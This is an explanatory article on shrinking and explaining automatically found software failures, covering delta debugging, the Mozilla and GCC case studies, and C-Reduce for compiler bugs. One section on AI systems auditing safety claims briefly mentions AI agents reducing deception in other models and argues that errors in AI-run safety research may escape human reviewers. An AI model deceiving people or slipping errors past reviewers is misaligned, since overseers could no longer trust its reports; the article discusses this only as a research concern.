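# Shrinking and explaining automatically found failure cases so that people can check them

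## What it takes to check a failure found by a machine

In automated testing, a computer searches for inputs that make a piece of software fail. It can find failures faster than anyone can read them, and they are often hard to read, such as a million characters of random text or the full transcript of an AI agent's work. Researchers have developed methods that shrink a failure until a person can understand it, and others that explain it. These methods differ in how much the person can then confirm alone and how much they have to take on trust from the machine.

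A *failure case* is an input, program, prompt or transcript on which a system does something it should not. A *counterexample* is a failure case offered as proof that a general claim about the system is false. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), for example, the claim was that a small simulated computer never lets secret data affect what an outside observer can see, so one short program that leaks a secret is a counterexample.

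The simplest way to search is *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Property-based testing requires more of the programmer, who must write a rule that should hold for every input. A tool such as Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, then generates inputs to find one that breaks the rule.

Something has to decide whether a run counts as a failure, and testers call it the *test oracle*. It may be a crash detector, a comparison with a second program, a person, or a *judge model*, which is a language model that grades another model's behaviour. Good oracles are scarce because for most real programs nobody knows the right output in advance. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote the oracle or served as one. They found that in just over half, the oracle reached its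 verdicts without any specification of what the program should do. They advise asking, for any such oracle, what one could point to in defence of its verdict.

*Reduction*, or shrinking, replaces a failure case with a smaller one that the test oracle still marks as failing. A program that does this automatically is a *reducer*. Su's lecture slides, *Delta Debugging*, give the example of a random million-character input that crashed the Unix utility CRTPLOT. A reducer cut it to one character in 24 tests.

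### A sort that loses a number

Suppose that a programmer has written a routine to sort lists of numbers, and that it drops duplicates. Matela (2017), in *test-sort.hs*, published a routine of this kind as a demonstration. It takes the first number in the list, sorts all the smaller numbers, sorts all the larger ones, and joins the results with the first number in the middle. Any later number equal to the first goes into neither pile and disappears. A testing tool tries random lists on the routine and reports a failure on this one:

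```
[417, -88, 903, 12, -560, 271, 66, -349, 738, 154,
 -21, 585, 830, -702, 39, 496, -133, 257, 611, -947,
 74, 322, -415, 869, 5, -278, 543, 190, -636, 781,
 108, -59, 271, 654, -811, 347, -196, 920, 28, -484]
```

The list has forty numbers and the routine returns thirty-nine. A reader who wants to know what went missing must compare the two lists item by item, or write a program to do it. (It is 271, which stands in sixth place and again in thirty-third.)

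A reducer deletes numbers and reruns the routine after each deletion. The failure persists as long as both copies of 271 remain, so the reducer removes the other thirty-eight numbers and leaves `[271, 271]`. Next it tries simpler numbers. A reducer that changes one number at a time gets stuck here, because `[0, 271]` contains no repeat and sorts correctly. One that can change equal numbers together reaches `[0, 0]`, for which the routine returns `[0]`.

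Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos (2026) explain in *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* that a reducer's search typically stops at a local minimum, a case that none of the reducer's own steps can improve, even though there may be a smaller failing case that it never tried. Many reducers guarantee only that their result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. Even so, a local minimum is usually far better than the original case. In one of their examples, a random test of a search tree (a branching structure for storing sorted data) failed on a tree with 31 entries, only one of which was needed to reproduce the failure.

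### Did it happen, is it a fault, and what caused it?

Someone who receives `[0, 0]` in a bug report may want to know whether the failure happened, whether it counts as a fault, and what caused it. Maintainers reject reports on all three grounds. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The reasons for rejection included that nobody could reproduce the failure, the program was behaving as intended, or the reporter's technical claims were wrong.

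The easiest thing to check is whether the failure happened. The reader can run the sorting routine on `[0, 0]` and see that two numbers went in and only one came out, without a second sorting program to compare against. The same check works on the forty-item list, but most people would need a program to do it. A reader who checks neither input is relying on the tool's log.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes certifying algorithms, which return each answer with a *witness*, extra information that lets a simple checker confirm the answer is right, so the user doesn't have to trust the program. For example, a program that gives 6 as the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 can add that 6 = 18 − 12. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 6, and the user only has to check that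 6 divides both. A failing case that the reader can run is a witness in this sense, but only for the narrow claim that the program gives this output on this input. It is a weaker witness for systems whose behavior varies between runs, as language models' usually does, because a rerun may pass where the last one failed.

The reproducer, a script or set of steps meant to trigger the failure, can also be faulty. In the bug reports that Liu and colleagues studied, maintainers rejected 23.53% of the reproducers disclosed as AI-generated, against 5.14% of the others, though the AI-generated sample was small. A reproducer that does not work is at least easy to catch, because the maintainer can run it and see that the failure does not occur.

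Whether the behaviour is a fault depends on what the routine is for. If its author wanted each value to appear once, as with the `-u` option of the Unix `sort` command, then `[0]` is the correct answer to `[0, 0]` and the report is mistaken. The reader can consult a specification or ask the author. Otherwise they accept the oracle's verdict, and different oracles can give different verdicts on the same output. The example on the Hypothesis home page compares a sort's output with that of Python's built-in sort, which would catch the missing number. The example that opens the Hypothesis documentation checks that the output is in order and contains the same *set* of values as the input. Because a set ignores repeats, a routine that drops duplicates would pass this check on lists of whole numbers.

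A reader can usually recognise a crash as a failure without having to judge what the program should do, since hardly anyone wants a program to crash. But crashes are a small share of what some current tools find. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) covers 180 bugs that its researchers found with tests written by language models and reported to developers. Only 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. Checking the other 156 requires a judgement about what the program should do.

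People do not always agree when they make that judgement. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent test 100 Python packages, and two of the researchers separately graded 50 of its reports. Their first verdicts agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After discussion, they accepted 56% of the reports as valid bugs. Maintainers could still disagree with a report that the team thought good enough to send them. One report correctly stated that a function for computing the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that was not a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from a difference between calendars, though they granted that it was confusing. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) describes software engineering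 as partly a social process, in which one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

Establishing what caused a failure takes an experiment. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) start from the common definition of a cause as a preceding event without which the effect would not have occurred. They argue that only testing can therefore prove a cause, by removing the suspected circumstance and checking whether the failure disappears. In Matela's routine, the suspected cause is the repeated number, so the reader removes the repeat and runs `[0, 1]`. The routine returns both numbers. The alternative to testing is to accept a diagnosis that the tool supplies with the case.

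A reducer does part of this experimental work in advance, because each deletion that preserves the failure shows that the failure did not need the deleted part. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* describes a reducer that relabels secret data as public wherever the failure survives the change, so that any secret label left in the final case would be one that mattered. For one bug, the reducer cut random counterexamples of 20 to 40 instructions down to four instructions.

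### What `[0, 0]` leaves open

Hypothesis' *Testing performance optimizations* gives a second sorting routine. The routine splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the two by repeatedly taking the smaller of the numbers at the front. The test compares its output with that of a slower sort that works. The tool reports a failure on `[0, 0]`, for which the routine returns `[0]`.

This routine's merging step stops as soon as one half runs out and discards whatever remains in the other. The obvious guess, that it drops duplicates too, is wrong. Tracing the code by hand on `[0, 1]`, which has no duplicates, gives `[0]`. Every non-empty list comes back as just its smallest number, because each merge of two one-number lists yields another one-number list. Given the forty numbers above, the routine would return `[-947]`, and nobody would have thought of duplicates after seeing that. The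 long case was harder to check by eye, but it gave better evidence about the cause, and reduction removed that evidence.

It also made a total failure look like a corner case. A writer on the Hypothesis blog similarly complains that shrinking sometimes makes a bug seem much less interesting than it is.

A reduced case can also leave out evidence of other bugs. If Matela's routine also mishandled very large numbers, `[0, 0]` would show no sign of it, because a reducer keeps only what one failure needs. The reduced case may not even show the original failure. A reducer usually checks that the smaller case fails but not why, so it can start from one bug and end on another. Programmers call this *slippage*, and Hypothesis' *When multiple bugs attack* describes it as very common.

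A failing case cannot show that the specification is right. The input `[0, 0]` shows that the routine and the oracle disagree. If users need distinct values but the specification requires the routine to keep every item, the specification needs correcting. A shorter case only makes the disagreement easier to see.

### Six ways to present a failure

A reduced case is one format among several. The table sets out the main ones, using Matela's routine.

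| Format | For the sorting routine | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced runnable case | `[0, 0]` returns `[0]` | Run it |
| Pair of passing and failing cases | `[0, 0]` fails, `[0, 1]` passes | Run both and look at what differs |
| Set of contrasting cases | `[0, 0]` and `[7, 3, 7]` fail; `[0, 1]`, `[1, 0]` and the empty list pass | Guess the rule and try it on a new list |
| Critique: a written statement of what is wrong and where | "The line that builds the two piles leaves out numbers equal to the first" | Read that line and judge whether the statement is true |
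| Description of a pattern | "Fails on every list that contains a repeated number" | Make up lists with and without repeats and run them |
| Edited replay | The recorded run on forty numbers, restarted with the second 271 changed to 272, returns all forty | Compare the two endings |

The pair is enough to tell the two faulty routines apart, since `[0, 1]` passes on Matela's and fails on the merge sort. A critique states the cause directly, but a reader who cannot follow the code cannot test it. A description of a pattern covers lists that nobody has tried yet, so it is more useful than a single case if it is true and more misleading if it is false.

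*Replay* means running a system again from a chosen point in a recorded transcript, with or without changes to its input. A sorting routine does not need replay, because anyone can rerun it from the start. But when an AI agent misbehaves after several hours of work, starting over may produce an entirely different run, so restarting from just before the misbehavior is often more practical.

### When an AI system looks for flaws in safety claims

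Claims about the safety of AI systems are often general, such as that a model refuses every request for help with a certain weapon or that it does not deceive its users. A failure case is a counterexample to such a claim, and AI systems are increasingly able to search for counterexamples and write up what they find.

Sometimes people can choose the oracle in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on reducing faults such as deception in other models, and their remedies were judged on benchmarks chosen beforehand. Much safety research has no test this definite. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that errors in such research will be harder to catch when AI agents do the work, even if no agent is trying to mislead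 anyone. Agents can produce more research than reviewers have time to read carefully. Training on human approval also tends to leave behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and some arguments may be too difficult for reviewers to assess. The researchers give reasons for this forecast but do not measure how often it happens.

There is some evidence that experts already struggle to judge AI-written objections. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) re-examines a 2024 study in which two safety experts graded 171 such objections to two safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. One safety case covered a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other covered the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Neither expert had anything they could run to check an objection. Their grades for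 whether an objection gave a good reason for doubt matched on 42 of the 75 cruise-control objections, which is about what chance would produce. This result is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because both experts gave most of the objections high marks, which raises the agreement expected from chance.

Readers who can't check a machine's findings themselves may also be poor at telling a reliable machine from an unreliable one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When participants learned after each conversation whether they had been right, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the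 accurate assistant 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. The participants were not auditing software, but a person who reads a fluent report of a flaw and cannot run anything to test it is in much the same position as the group without feedback.

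## Delta debugging: a crashing web page cut to one line

In July 1999 the developers of Mozilla, the open-source browser behind Netscape 6, had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified. Such a report might say that printing a certain page crashed the browser, without showing which of the page's hundreds of lines caused the crash. Netscape's product manager asked for volunteers to simplify the reports by hand, in an event called the Mozilla BugAThon. As Hildebrandt and Zeller recount in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (2000), five simplified reports earned an invitation to the launch party, and twenty earned a T-shirt signed by the engineers. Ian Hickson stayed up until 5:40 a.m. on the first night and simplified 18.

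The call also told volunteers to stop once cutting anything more made the bug disappear. A computer can apply the same rule if it can check automatically whether the bug is still there. The two researchers, then at the University of Passau, turned the rule into an algorithm called *ddmin*, short for minimizing delta debugging. (A delta is a difference, here between an input that works and one that fails.) *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) gives the full account, with a companion algorithm and more experiments.

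### How ddmin works

A user of ddmin supplies a failing input, a way of cutting it into elements, and an automatic test. The elements can be lines, characters, mouse clicks, compiler options or, in later work, the words of a prompt. The test runs the program on whatever elements ddmin has kept and returns one of three outcomes:

- *fail*: the failure under investigation occurred;
- *pass*: it did not occur;
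- *unresolved*: the run does not settle the matter, for example because the compiler rejected a shortened program as invalid.

The full input must fail and the empty input must pass. The algorithm then works like this:

1. Split the current input into parts of about equal size, starting with two.
2. Run each part on its own. If one fails, throw away everything else and start again on that part, split in two.
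3. If no part fails, run each *complement*, which is everything except one part. If a complement fails, throw away the missing part and carry on with one part fewer, so that the pieces stay the same size.
4. If no complement fails either, split the input into twice as many parts and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when every part is a single element and nothing fails.

Step 2 removes most of the input at once if a small part fails on its own, but this seldom happens because a small part seldom contains everything the failure needs. Step 3 removes less, but the large complement it tests is more likely to fail. Trying both takes extra tests but makes the search less likely to stall.

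Zeller and Hildebrandt's worked example has eight elements, and the test fails only when elements 1, 7 and 8 are all present. If only some of those three are present, the result is unresolved, and if none are, the test passes.

| Elements left | Number of parts | Tests | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | 1234 and 5678: unresolved | Split into four |
| 1 to 8 | 4 | Parts 12 and 78: unresolved; 34 and 56: pass. Complement 345678: unresolved; 125678: **fail** | Drop 3 and 4 |
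| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 | Complement 5678: unresolved; 1278: **fail** | Drop 5 and 6 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 2 | 12 and 78: already known | Split into four |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4 | Parts 1, 7 and 8: unresolved; 2: pass. Complement 278: unresolved; 178: **fail** | Drop 2 |
| 1, 7, 8 | 3 | Complements 78, 18 and 17: unresolved | Stop |

Zeller and Hildebrandt count 19 different tests, leaving out those whose results were already known. They missed two repeats, 5678 in the third row and 78 in the last, so a program that stored every result would need only 17 tests.

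### How small is 1-minimal?

The ideal result would be the smallest failing input of all, which Zeller and Hildebrandt call the global minimum. They call an input *minimal* if no smaller selection of its own elements fails. Checking either property by testing alone would take far too long, because an input of *n* elements has 2ⁿ possible selections, and only the results for the empty and full inputs are known at the start. The 77-character program described below would need about 1.5 × 10²³ runs, which would have taken the researchers' PC some 200 trillion years at about 21 runs a second. *WDD* (2024), a later paper on the same algorithm, notes that finding the global minimum is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. It describes 1-minimality as the standard that later reducers adopted instead.

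ddmin's result is 1-minimal because the algorithm stops only when each part is a single element and no complement fails. At that point, each complement is the current input with one element removed, so the last round of tests has covered every one-element deletion, and none preserves the failure.

A 1-minimal case can still be larger than it needs to be. Suppose that a calculator program crashes whenever it divides by zero, and that the failing input is `(1/0)`. Removing one bracket, the `1` or the `0` causes a syntax error instead, and removing the slash leaves `(10)`, which the calculator evaluates normally. Since removing any single character prevents the crash, the input is 1-minimal and ddmin returns it unchanged. But `1/0` also crashes the calculator. ddmin would have to delete both brackets in one step to find it, and because they are at opposite ends of the input, none of the parts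 or complements it tests is `1/0`. Lecture notes from the University of Washington say that ddmin generally leaves removable elements behind for this reason, that the split separates two elements that belong together.

One remedy is to require 2-minimality, which means also trying every pair of deletions, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the input's length. Another is to make the reducer handle brackets in pairs. *AutoDiDact* (2026) matches opening delimiters with closing ones so that it can delete both together. However, its main procedure never deletes a delimiter by itself, so the result may not be 1-minimal at the character level until a further pass has checked that.

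The number of tests depends on the input. In the best case, a single element causes the failure and every input that contains it fails. ddmin then works as a binary search and needs at most two tests for each halving, or 2 log₂ *n* in all. In the worst case, nothing fails until the parts are single elements, which takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2*n* tests, or about 4*n*. After that, only the last complement fails in each round, so each round removes one element and takes two tests for each element left. This adds *n*² − *n* tests, for a total of *n*² + 3*n*. For a program of 755 characters, these formulas give about 19 tests at best and 572,290 at worst, and the real run took a little over 730.

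Cleve and Zeller applied ddmin to the statements a program executes, which can number in the billions, and called the quadratic worst case a severe penalty. Kumbhakern, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Dr. DD* that some of the work is unnecessary. ddmin starts over after a successful deletion whatever the size of the parts, but 1-minimality requires restarts only when the parts are single elements. Removing the other restarts still leaves a quadratic worst case, which they trace to causal chains among the elements.

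Even the final check can be slow, because confirming that *m* elements are all necessary takes at least *m* tests. When Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random text to FLEX, a Unix tool that generates text scanners, ddmin cut a million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests. It then took more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character.

### Printing one tag

To contribute to the BugAThon, the two researchers picked report 24735 from Mozilla's database. The person who filed it had opened the database's search page and printed it to a file with the bottom and right margins set to .50. When they did exactly the same thing again, the browser crashed.

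The researchers had two inputs to shrink, the user's actions and the page. A recording tool captured the session as 711 events, 95 of them user actions such as moving the mouse or pressing a key. For each test, the researchers' program started Mozilla, replayed a selection of those actions, and waited a few seconds for a crash. After 82 runs, which took 21 minutes, three actions remained: pressing Alt+P to open the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The crash did not depend on the margins, the file name, the choice of printing to a file, or the second print run, which the reporter had mentioned.

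The page was 896 lines long. After 57 runs, ddmin had cut it to one:

```
<SELECT NAME="priority" MULTIPLE SIZE=7>
```

This is the HTML tag that opens a selection list. A second pass, character by character, cut it to `<SELECT>` in 26 tests. The researchers had made this last cut by hand for the 2000 paper and apologized for it in a footnote. The bug report can now be a single sentence saying that printing `<SELECT>` crashes the browser.

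Anyone with that version of Mozilla could confirm this in a minute by typing eight characters into a file and printing it. A crash is also plainly a fault, so a reader does not have to trust ddmin on either point, or even know that a program did the shrinking. The reader also learns that the trouble lies somewhere in the code that prints selection lists. That is a large part of what an engineer needs, but the test case does not show what that code does wrong.

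### What a reader learns from 77 characters

The second case was harder to read. GCC, the GNU C compiler, crashed on a 755-character program when optimization was on. The program contained a loop interleaved with a multi-way branch, a construction that is legal in C but odd enough to make most programmers suspicious. It turned out to be irrelevant. Two tests reduced the program to 188 characters, all of them from a plain-looking function called `mult`. Another 731 tests, which took 34 seconds, brought it down to 77. Nearly half of those make up this loop:

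```
for(;;){i=i+j+1;z[i]=z[i]*(z[0]+0);}
```

The rest declares a function, now called `t`, along with its variables, and ends with `return z[n];`. The reader can again confirm the failure by running the compiler. The code is nonsense, since the loop never ends and `i` and `j` have no starting values. That does not matter for a crash, because a compiler should either reject bad code or translate it without crashing. If the bug had been that GCC translated a program *wrongly*, the missing starting values would have made the test case useless, since C does not define what such a program should do. Reducers for that kind of bug have to keep the program valid as well as small.

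The 77 remaining characters show that spaces, the function's name and the rest of the original program played no part in the crash. They are less informative about what did. Zeller and Hildebrandt compare reduction to repeating a plane crash with less and less on board. The plane still crashes without its seats or coffee machine, until only a pilot, wings, fuel, engines and a runway remain. Each of these is necessary for the crash because the plane couldn't leave the ground without it, but that is no evidence that any of them is defective. Similarly, many of the 77 characters are needed to keep the program valid, which is no evidence that they trigger the bug. In the logged final tests, ddmin tried to delete each character from `z[0]` to `return`, and each attempt produced an invalid program. The closing bracket after `+0`, for example, is there because C requires it. The statement `return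 z[n];` may be there because the crash depends on it, or only because it has to be removed all at once, and a 1-minimal result doesn't distinguish the two.

The researchers then applied ddmin to the compiler's settings. GCC had 31 options that influence optimization, and turning on all of them made the crash disappear. They treated the removal of each option as one element for ddmin to minimize. After seven tests, ddmin identified an option, `-ffast-math`, that prevented the crash by itself. They excluded that option and ran ddmin again, which identified a second, `-fforce-addr`, after another seven tests. The remaining 29 together did not prevent the crash. The researchers could send the maintainers a one-line program, the fact that the crash needed optimization, and the two options that stopped it, all of which a maintainer could check in a few seconds. They still could not tell where in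 GCC the defect was.

### Isolating the difference between passing and failing

The companion algorithm, *dd*, is designed to find one difference that causes the failure, rather than to shrink the whole case. In the plane analogy, it compares the crash with a safe flight and makes the two more and more alike until the only difference left is, say, a piece of metal on the runway.

The algorithm, dd, keeps a passing input and a larger failing input that contains it, starting with the empty input and the full one. It splits the difference between them into parts, then tests the passing input with a part added or the failing input with a part removed. If the result passes, it replaces the passing input, and if it fails, it replaces the failing one, so the difference shrinks either way. dd moves to smaller parts only when every test is unresolved. It ends with a 1-minimal difference, meaning that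 adding any single element of it to the passing input stops that input from passing, and removing any single element of it from the failing input stops that input from failing.

ddmin makes progress only when a test fails, whereas dd also makes progress when a test passes. If no test is unresolved, each one halves the gap, so dd needs at most log₂ *n* tests and always ends with a difference of exactly one element. Its worst case is the same as ddmin's. The savings in the experiments were large:

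| Failing input | Left by ddmin | ddmin's tests | Difference found by dd | dd's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one-line HTML page | 8 characters | 26 | 1 character | 7 |
| The GCC program | 77 characters | 731 | 2 characters | 59 |
| 10,000 random characters for FLEX | 6,749 characters | 37,029 | 1 character | 23 |
| A million random characters for UL, which handles underlining | 516 characters | 2,307 | 1 character | 22 |

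In the last two rows, a run counted as a failure only if the program crashed at the same point as before. When any crash counted, FLEX's result shrank to 2,121 characters, which suggests that ddmin had switched to a different bug.

On the HTML line, dd ended with this text, which prints without trouble:

```
SELECT NAty" MULTIPLE SIZE=7>
```

Adding a `<` before `SELECT` crashes the browser. A reader who knows HTML can see that the character turns ordinary text into a tag, but must also look past the leftover text after `SELECT`, which both versions share. Zeller and Hildebrandt acknowledged that a programmer who receives a difference has to keep its context in mind, and that dd does not minimize that context. For FLEX, the context was about 7,800 random characters. They hoped that future debugging tools would highlight what two runs had in common and where they differed.

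### Is the difference a cause?

The researchers say that the isolated difference is a cause of the failure. They wrote in the 2000 paper that studying a program's code can only rule causes out: "analysis disproves causality, and testing proves it." They are right by Cleve and Zeller's definition of a cause, because the two runs are identical except for the isolated difference, and only one fails. Anybody can repeat both runs to check the claim without having to trust the tool.

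This is a modest claim, however, because a failure usually has many causes of this kind, and dd returns whichever one it happens to reach. UL, for example, crashes on 516 or more printable characters in a row, evidently because they overrun a block of memory set aside for them. dd returns a passing input of 515 characters and a failing input with one more. The extra character is a cause, but so is each of the other 515, since removing any of them would also have prevented the crash. An engineer wants to know that the line was too long, which is a fact about the whole input that neither dd nor ddmin can express in the elements it returns. An attentive reader might guess it from the two lengths, and Zeller and Hildebrandt did work it out after seeing ddmin stop at 516 characters on eight different random inputs.

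The GCC crash has the same difficulty, though it is easier to miss. In the `mult` function, dd isolated the two characters `i=` in `i=i+j+1`. Without them the program compiles. The researchers took this to suggest a problem with how GCC substituted `i+j+1` into the line below. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (2002), Zeller compared the compiler's internal state in a passing and a failing run, and found a different explanation for what looks like the same crash. The program contained an addition of 1.0, which put an addition operator into GCC's internal representation of the code. The operator led to a cycle in what should have been a tree, which made the compiler crash. A program that tried to follow such a tree to its ends would never finish, which fits the earlier observation that GCC used up all its stack memory before crashing.

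Both the `i=` and the addition may well be necessary for the crash, but a maintainer who knew only about the `i=` would start by looking at the wrong operation, or at least a less helpful one. The chain is more useful because it leads through the compiler's own data to something plainly wrong there. The 77-character program also helps if its crash is the same one. It fails with `+0` where the original had `+1.0`, so the crash depends on the addition and not on the number added.

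The cause that ddmin finds may explain why the reduced input fails but not why the original did. The Mozilla search page had several `SELECT` tags, and ddmin returned one of them. Deleting that tag from the original page would presumably not have stopped the crash, so by the researchers' own definition the tag caused the crash of the reduced page but not the crash that the user reported. The distinction is harmless here because the tags are interchangeable, but Zeller and Hildebrandt give an example where it matters. Suppose a program fails whenever an opening tag lacks its closing tag, and the input is `<A></A><B>`. The failure is caused by `<B>`, but ddmin may try `<A>` alone, which also fails because its closing tag has been removed. The result is a correct, runnable, 1-minimal failure case that directs the reader to a tag that was properly closed in the original input. Zeller and Hildebrandt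 could not see how to detect this with the test alone, short of trying an exponential number of combinations, and left it for future work.

### Which half of the idea lasted

In a 2025 retrospective, also titled *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt name the reduction of program inputs as the most popular application of delta debugging. In 2002 they had argued that isolation was generally much more efficient than simplification, and that for the debugging tools they hoped to see, a pair of cases with a minimal difference would be "far preferable" to one simplified case. People seem to have preferred the single small case anyway. The compiler researcher John Regehr reported in *Generalizing and Criticizing Delta Debugging* that he had not found many practical uses for the isolating algorithm. A likely reason is that a reduced case can go straight into a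 bug report, while a difference comes with thousands of characters of context that somebody has to understand first.

Regehr also criticized ddmin. His group used four reducers in its search for compiler bugs, but none was a straightforward version of the published algorithm, which the group could not get to work well without substantial changes. On highly structured inputs such as C programs, he wrote, deleting ever smaller chunks often gets stuck long before the case is fully reduced. His group's tools also replaced variables with constants, or removed a function's argument from every place that mentioned it. He saw a major gap in the 2002 paper because it did not address whether a shortened input was still valid. He thought the paper's lasting contribution was to name and popularize an idea that was already in circulation. Zeller and Hildebrandt had cited Don Slutz, who shrank failing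 database queries in 1998 on the grounds that no vendor would take a 1,000-line query seriously. One of Regehr's readers objected that the earlier methods seemed to remove a single unit at a time, and that starting with large chunks made the search fast.

The criticism about structure is fair, since the GCC log contains a long run of deletions that only produced invalid programs. It applies less to the Mozilla case, because a browser accepts almost any text as a page, so nearly every test gave a usable result. ddmin also needs failures that occur reliably. *Analysis of Lithium's algorithm*, which describes a later reducer similar to ddmin, gives the example of a huge file that crashes Firefox 2% of the time. Most tests on such a file pass by luck, so the reducer treats the deleted lines as necessary and progress becomes very slow.

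Automation did not end the work that Mozilla's volunteers had done by hand. In the Mozilla bug thread where early versions of Lithium were posted, the tool's author says that its output usually got reduced further by hand, and that this would have been necessary anyway.

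## Compiler bugs: keeping a reduced program valid and the bug the same

A nonsensical 77-character program was useful to GCC's maintainers because it crashed the compiler. A compiler can also finish without reporting an error but produce a program that computes the wrong answer, which is called a *wrong-code* bug. To report one, a person needs a C program with a definite correct result. A reducer that deletes text without checking how this changes the program's meaning can easily leave a program that has no such result.

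*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of searching for compiler bugs with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Different compilers translate the same program, and if the results print different output, at least one compiler is wrong. The researchers reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently mistranslated valid code. John Regehr, who filed the reports, eventually submitted about 500. He recalls in *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* that the slow part of the work was no longer finding bugs but shrinking the programs by hand. The programs were long because Csmith found the most bugs when they averaged 81 KB.

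### A deletion that clears the compiler

Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, explain the difficulty with a very small program:

```
int main (void) {
  int x;
  x = 2;
  return x + 1;
}
```

Suppose one compiler translates this program correctly, so that it returns 3, and another has a bug that makes it return something else. The test oracle accepts any program that gives different results under the two compilers. A reducer then deletes the line `x = 2;`, which leaves a program that adds 1 to a variable nobody has set. This is *undefined behaviour* in C, which means the language standard allows the compiled program to return any value, or to do anything else. On a common Linux system, the shortened program returns different numbers under GCC and Clang, even with optimization off, so the oracle accepts it.

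The reducer has now lost the bug and is unlikely to find it again, because it builds every later candidate on this one. It will finish with a short program on which two compilers disagree even though neither is wrong. Every compiler team that Regehr and colleagues had dealt with ignored reports of such programs, or did worse. The makers of the Keil C compiler said on their website that fewer than 1% of the bug reports they received were about actual bugs.

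Syntax errors don't cause this problem, because the compiler rejects the candidate and the reducer tries another. But no compiler can tell in general whether a program will read past the end of an array or follow an invalid pointer when it runs. The 1999 C standard lists 190 kinds of undefined behavior besides the use of uninitialized variables.

### What C-Reduce does besides deleting

Regehr and colleagues built three reducers, and the most successful was C-Reduce. Its user supplies a failing program and a script to serve as the test oracle. C-Reduce runs a collection of *passes*, each of which looks for one kind of simplification. If the oracle accepts an edit, C-Reduce keeps it. Otherwise it undoes the edit and tries the same one at the next possible place. It repeats all the passes until none of them can change anything.

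The 2012 version had more than 50 transformations, of five kinds:

- small edits to neighbouring symbols, such as replacing a number with 0 or 1, or `a+b` with `a`;
- edits in two places at once, such as removing a pair of brackets but keeping what is inside them;
- deleting runs of lines, much as ddmin does;
- reformatting the whole program with a standard tool;
- thirty rewrites of the sort that compilers perform, such as removing a parameter from a function and from every call to it, or replacing a call with the body of the function.

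The second kind solves the problem that stops ddmin on `(1/0)`, where the two brackets must be deleted together. The rewrites go further, making changes that deleting a single stretch of text could not. Some make the program longer at first, such as copying a function's body into the place that calls it so that the reducer can then delete the function. Regehr and colleagues also wanted the program to be readable, not just short. Changing a C union into a struct adds at least a byte but makes the program considerably easier to read.

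They tested the reducers on 98 programs from Csmith, 57 that crashed a compiler and 41 that triggered wrong-code bugs. They compared the reducers with Berkeley delta, a line-based version of ddmin that was popular with compiler developers.

| | Wrong-code bugs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Original program, average | 58,208 bytes | 108,608 bytes |
| After Berkeley delta | 7,256 bytes | 10,407 bytes |
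| After C-Reduce | 258 bytes | 151 bytes |
| C-Reduce's average time | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |

The middle-sized result for the wrong-code bugs was reduced from 94 KB to 258 bytes, which is short enough for a person to read. The program has two records, `a` and `b`, of three whole numbers each, and sets `b` to 0, 0, 1. It copies `b` into `a`, copies `a` onto itself, and prints the third number in `a`. Anyone who can read a little C can tell that the answer is 1 without comparing the output of a second compiler. GCC 4.3.0 got it wrong at one optimization setting. Since the program does hardly anything except copy records, it also gives a maintainer a good idea of where to look for the bug.

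Another of their reduced programs is harder to judge. It stores the number 30155 in memory and reads it back in two ways, as an ordinary short integer and as a 13-bit field. GCC 4.4.0 printed 30155 both times. A signed 13-bit field can only hold numbers from −4096 to 4095, so the second answer has to be wrong. The last 13 bits of 30155 give the correct answer, −2613. But this is a compiler bug only if C allows a program to store a number one way and read it back another. An annex to the standard appeared to leave the result unspecified, but a footnote added in a later correction permits it, and Regehr and colleagues relied on that footnote. A maintainer who did not know about it might have closed the report in good faith.

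Some programs that trigger compiler bugs cannot be made small. A compiler keeps values in a limited number of processor registers and has to move some to memory when it runs out, so a mistake in that code may appear only in programs with many variables. C-Reduce also had difficulty reducing C++ programs that use templates heavily, and Regehr later wrote that he was frustrated to have created 69 passes based on the Clang compiler and still find code they could not remove.

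### Who decides that a program is valid?

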